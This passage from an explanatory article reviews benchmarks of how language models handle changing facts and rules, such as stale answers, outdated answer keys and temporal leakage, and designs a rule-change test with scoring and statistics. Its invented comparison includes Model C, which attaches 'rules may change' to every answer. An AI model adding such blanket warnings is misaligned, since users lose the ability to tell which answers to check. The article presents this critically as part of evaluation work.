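Dividing by the number of characters makes the scores comparable between models that split text differently. Models did gradually worse on newer BBC news, but their scores on new Wikipedia articles stayed flat. In a sample of each, GPT-4o classed 98% of the Wikipedia text as historical, compared with 8% of the BBC text. A new article on the history of India, for example, tests little recent knowledge.

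The forecasting half consists of multiple-choice questions from a prediction platform, such as what a president's approval rating will be on a given day. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 got 66% right on questions from before its release and between 36% and 47% in each two-month period afterwards. The researchers conclude that stronger models tend to decline faster. But a model may remember the outcomes of the older questions, while it has to forecast the newer ones, so accuracy can drop more for a model that remembers more.

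FreshBench also compares a model's accuracy on questions from different periods before its release. Most models did better on older questions than on those from the last 20 months, which the researchers call nostalgia bias. The reverse, neophilia bias, was rare. Some of this gap may come from missing knowledge, because training data ends months before release. These comparisons don't test whether a model can tell which rule is in force today.

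### Recalling facts for a given date

*CHROKNOWLEDGE* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) presents ChroKnowBench, which tests models on the same fact as it stood in successive years. The benchmark contains about 37,600 facts from general knowledge, medicine and law, half of which changed during the period covered. In the legal items, models fill in blanks in US federal regulations from 2010 to 2023.

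All 11 models tended to do worse on recent years. They also did worse at writing an answer than at picking one from a list or judging a statement true or false, and in law the true-or-false scores were far higher. People who ask about a rule don't supply options, so multiple-choice tests probably overstate how well a model would serve them.

The researchers tried to improve recall by showing models their own answers for neighbouring years. For facts that had stayed the same, this raised the share that models knew in every year by 11.5 percentage points in medicine, 3.1 in law and 2.8 in general knowledge. For facts that had changed, the gain was only 10% to 30% as large, presumably because copying a neighbouring year's answer works only if nothing has changed. The benchmark has a similar weakness. The researchers filled gaps in its records by carrying the previous year's answer forward, so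 some of its "correct" answers may be out of date.

*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on changing facts about countries, companies, athletes and organisations. Average accuracy was about 80% for heads of state, 56% for companies, 43% for athletes and 26% for organisations. The best model, GPT-4o, has a published average of 79.4%, but that figure leaves out the hardest of the ten tasks, naming who held a post a certain number of days after a given date. With that task included, its average is 75.9%.

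The most relevant task pairs a question about a past date with a paragraph about the present. Adding the paragraph lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 72% to 57%, and that of Phi-4, a smaller model, from 48% to 10%. Across five models, these paragraphs cut accuracy by 48% on average, while outdated paragraphs paired with questions about the present cut it by 18%. However, in the main scores, an outdated name and an invented one count as the same error, and the benchmark's questions always specify the country. The legal and medical tests described earlier vary the place or the date, but seldom both for the same rule.

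### Answer keys that go out of date

A test can also penalise a model for being right. SelfAware, a factuality test from 2023, still had China as the world's most populous country in its answer key in 2025, so a model that answered India lost a mark. *When Benchmarks Age* compared the keys of five popular tests with the answers that an automated web search found in July 2025:

| Test (year) | Outdated, as a share of time-sensitive questions | Outdated, as a share of all questions | Time-sensitive questions where GPT-4o mini lost a mark for a current answer |
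|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 37% | 0.8% | 20% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 64% | 8.8% | 17% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 24% | 2.5% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 37% | 7.2% | 23% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 28% | 3.2% | 22% |

The third column comes from a reviewer of the paper, who pointed out that the effect on a whole test is often small. The researchers replied that the bias falls entirely on time-sensitive questions. The reviewer's figures seem more relevant for a general knowledge test, but every question in a test of changing rules is time-sensitive.

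Some of these percentages look too high. BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers, so random answers would disagree with its key only half the time. For the Natural Questions figure to be right, GPT-4o mini would have to know the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated key (24.06 of every 24.19). The automated search and comparison may have produced some of the apparent changes. People who checked a sample of the search results judged 89.5% of them right.

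BoolQ also gives the model a passage to read with each question. With the passage, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the old answer key 12 percentage points more often than they matched current facts. Without it, they matched current facts slightly more often than the old key. A test with old documents and an old key therefore rewards a model for following outdated text.

### Using later knowledge to answer about the past

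Models can also apply a rule too early, for example by using the raised US standard deduction to judge an estimate from May 2025. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, measured this kind of error, which they call temporal leakage. In one of their four tasks, they told models to assume a date and asked when a later disaster, election or sports result had happened. They first checked that the model knew the real date, because a model can't leak what it doesn't know. If it then gave that date despite the assumed one, they counted a leak. Here are the leakage rates with different prompts:

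| Model | Event 7 days later, plain question | Same, told to use no later information | Same, asked to check its own answer | Event 1 year later, plain question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 38% | 34% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 27% | 3% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 98% | 20% | 86% |

Models leaked more when the event was close to the assumed date. This is a problem for questions about rules, because a single day can decide which rule applies.

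The questions' wording makes the rates look worse than they are, because describing an event as past encourages a model to supply its date. One of the paper's sample questions is also mistaken. It sets the date at 28 January 2012 and asks when the *Costa Concordia* ran aground, but the ship ran aground on 13 January, so a correct answer would leak no knowledge from after the set date.

In another task, models had to predict share prices. Telling GPT-4o not to use later information cut its leakage from 87% to 7%, but its forecasts became much worse, with the average gap between them and human analysts' predictions growing from 72 to 491. Low leakage is therefore of little use unless the answers are also good.

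These models are old, but newer results are similar. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) found that giving a model examples or having it check its own answers cut leakage on dated events by just over 50 percentage points. Neither method helped consistently when models had to write facts about a topic as of a past date. Training models to check their answers against the cutoff worked best.

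### A test built from rule changes

A deployer can combine the useful parts of these benchmarks in a fairly small test. It starts with 200 rule changes whose dates appear in official sources. For each change, the tester writes six questions, using a date before the change, a date after it or no date, and either giving the place or leaving it out. That makes 1,200 questions. Here are the right responses for Seattle's 2026 minimum wage, if the test runs in early December 2026:

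| Date in the question | Seattle named | No place named |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | $20.76 | Ask where the job is, or give a rate for that date and name the place |
| 15 January 2026 | $21.30 | The same |
| None | $21.30 | The same, for today's date |

About half of the changes a test covers should have taken effect after the model's knowledge cutoff. With too few of these, the test can't measure whether outdated answers become more common after the cutoff. *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026), a benchmark that asks for 916 amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law, each on a stated date, was partly meant to measure this. But for Claude Opus 5.5, only one of the 567 suitable questions concerned a value that took effect after the cutoff.

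The changes should also include some decreases, some rules a government has announced but not yet brought into force, and a few it cancelled. Otherwise a model could score well by always choosing the highest or newest figure. Some dates should fall within a week of the change, since models in ExAnte leaked most there.

The test also needs about 100 stable questions that resemble the others, such as "In what year did Florida's voters approve a $15 minimum wage?" The answer will always be 2020, so it needs no warning that it may be out of date. Without such questions, a model that warned about everything would look ideal.

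### Scoring the answers

The tester should give each answer one label for its content and another for any warning. The content can be correct, outdated, from the wrong place or invented. For questions about the past, the tester should also record whether a wrong figure is too old or too new, because a figure that is too new suggests the model used later knowledge. If the question omits a place the model needs, a reply that asks for it counts as correct.

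A warning is appropriate if it tells the user which part of the answer may have changed or depends on a place the user didn't give. Warnings about stable facts are unnecessary. Stating a date and place in the answer, as in "$21.30 in Seattle in 2026", doesn't count as a warning.

Nicolaysen's results show why stale and invented answers need separate labels. Without search, Opus 5.5 answered 46.7% of the 880 questions in the main analysis correctly. Only 6.5% of its answers matched an earlier value of the rule, while about 41% appeared nowhere in the rule's recorded history. Some of these may be real values from before the records begin. A deployer who assumed most errors were stale would have focused on the less common kind of error.

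In 219 of the benchmark's 880 questions, the previous value was the same as the current one, so a stale answer would have counted as correct. It is therefore best to use only questions whose old and new answers differ.

A random guess can also be mistaken for an outdated answer, especially when a rule has had many earlier values it could match. In Nicolaysen's second run, outdated answers were 17.8 percentage points more common for values that took effect after the models' cutoffs. When he counted only the most recent earlier value as outdated, the difference shrank to 3.9 points and could have been chance. The same could happen with places, because an answer key that lists all 50 states will match more invented wages than one that lists three. The tester should choose a short list of likely wrong places for each question before seeing any answers.

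### How much 200 questions can show

If a model gives stale answers to 30 of the 200 questions that name the place but no date, its stale rate is 15%. A standard approximation for the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of questions. Here that gives 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or 4.9 percentage points, so the rate for rules of this kind is probably between 10% and 20%. With 50 questions the margin would be about 10 points, and getting it down to 2.5 points would take 800.

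The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but the six versions of a question share a rule, so the full test is less precise than 1,200 independent questions would be. Successive years of the same rule overlap too. Nicolaysen's 880 questions came from only 96 such series. The formula would put the margin on Opus 5.5's 46.7% at 3.3 points, but when he allowed for the series, the interval ran from 35.4% to 56.2%, about 10 points either way. The 880 questions gave about as much precision as 90 independent ones. A tester should take the 200 changes from as many different rules as possible.

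When comparing two models on the same questions, it helps to look only at the questions where one gives a stale answer and the other doesn't. Suppose Model A gives 30 stale answers and Model B gives 20. If both fail on 15 of the same questions, A alone fails on 15 and B alone on 5. McNemar's test calculates how often 20 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly, which is about 4% of the time, so the difference is probably real. If both fail on only 5 of the same questions, the split is 25 to 15. Coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time, so the same totals would be much weaker evidence.

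### Equal accuracy, different risks

Accuracy alone can hide the difference that matters most to users. Here are three invented models that each get 150 of 200 questions right:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong answers with a proper warning | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong answers with only a vague warning | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong answers with no warning | 40 | 10 | 0 |
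| Needless warnings on 100 stable questions | 3 | 12 | 100 |

All three models are 75% accurate. But a user of Model A gets a wrong answer with no warning 20% of the time, compared with 5% for Model B. The margins of error are about 5.5 and 3 points, so the gap is too large to be chance. Model C never gives a wrong answer without a warning, but only because it attaches "rules may change" to every answer, so its users can't tell which ones to check.

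For most questions about rules, Model B is the best choice, even with its nine extra needless warnings. When a wrong answer would do little harm, some deployers might prefer Model A. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) makes a related comparison between what models get right and what they say they know, using 2,226 facts. Users rely on the two matching, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

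### With and without search

The test should run once with search off and once with it on. The first run shows what the model does when search fails or the user has disabled it, including whether it warns users. The second run is closer to what most users will get. With the stable questions included, the two runs produce 2,600 answers per model.

Search can make answers worse as well as better. When EvolveBench gave models passages retrieved from Wikipedia, GPT-4o's accuracy on dated facts fell from 72% to 64%, and three other models lost between 8 and 13 points. The retriever often returned irrelevant paragraphs. Comparing a model's answers to each question with and without search shows which errors search fixed and which it introduced.

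When a model gets a question wrong with search on, a third run can supply the official page directly. If the model now answers correctly, the problem was the search. If it still answers incorrectly, it has trouble reading or applying the rule. Testers should run all the models they are comparing on the same day, because the web changes, and keep a copy of each page the models retrieve. Posting the questions and answers online would let a model look up the answers.

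### Keeping the key current

Most of the answer key doesn't expire, because 800 of the questions specify a date. Seattle's minimum wage on 15 December 2025 was $20.76, and only a rare retroactive change could alter an answer like that. On the day of the test, the tester has to recheck only the answers to the 400 undated questions, which come from 200 rules. Ahmed and colleagues used a fixed, numbered version of their collection for all their results and kept a separate version they could update. This lets people compare scores from different months even if the collection has changed.

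Automatic updating is cheap but not yet reliable enough. In its reply to the reviewer, *When Benchmarks Age* puts the cost of finding current answers to 798 questions at $49.53, or about 6 cents each. But at the measured accuracy of 89.5%, about 21 of 200 updated answers would be wrong. That is nearly as many as the 30 stale answers the test is meant to count, so a person should check each updated answer against the official source.

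Test writers need to check dates as carefully as amounts. Nicolaysen's final check of 40 items found no wrong values but two wrong start dates. A search for the same mistake found ten affected items, five of which had the wrong answer for the date in the question.

Even with a correct answer key, the test also gets easier over time, because each new model has learned more of the 200 changes in training. Scores can therefore improve without models handling time any better. Replacing the oldest changes with recent ones before testing a new model avoids this.

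### Whether to trust an automated grader

Ordinary software can compare a figure with the answer key consistently, but it is bad at reading replies. Nicolaysen's program required exactly one number on a marked line. It couldn't interpret 94% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, and it grouped refusals with badly formatted replies. A person or a language model has to judge the warning in a reply such as "It was $20.76 in 2025, so check the 2026 rate."

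Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested four models as graders. The answers cited internet standards, some of which a newer standard had replaced. The graders saw the titles, dates and summaries of both standards. Given a correct record of replacements as well, they caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. Here is how many of those 24 each grader caught:

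| Grader | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning that it had gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

An answer key that misses a rule change can therefore lead a grader to pass a stale answer even if the grader can see the newer rule. Warning the graders about gaps in the record helped three of them, but it also brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly said that 8 of 48 standards had been replaced when a newer one had only updated them. It had made no such mistakes with the incomplete record and no warning.

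The same study shows why graders should have to name the type of error. Without a record, the graders objected to 10 to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the current standard, but almost never because they thought the standard was out of date. Counting every objection as a stale answer would have badly overstated how often answers were stale.

A tester can correct for a grader's mistakes after grading a sample by hand:

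corrected rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a grader catches 90% of stale answers and wrongly labels 5% of the others as stale. If it labels 17.75% of all answers as stale, the corrected rate is (0.1775 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 15%. The hand-graded sample has to include plenty of stale answers, because 100 answers chosen at random would contain only about 15, too few to tell whether the grader catches 75% of them or nearly all.
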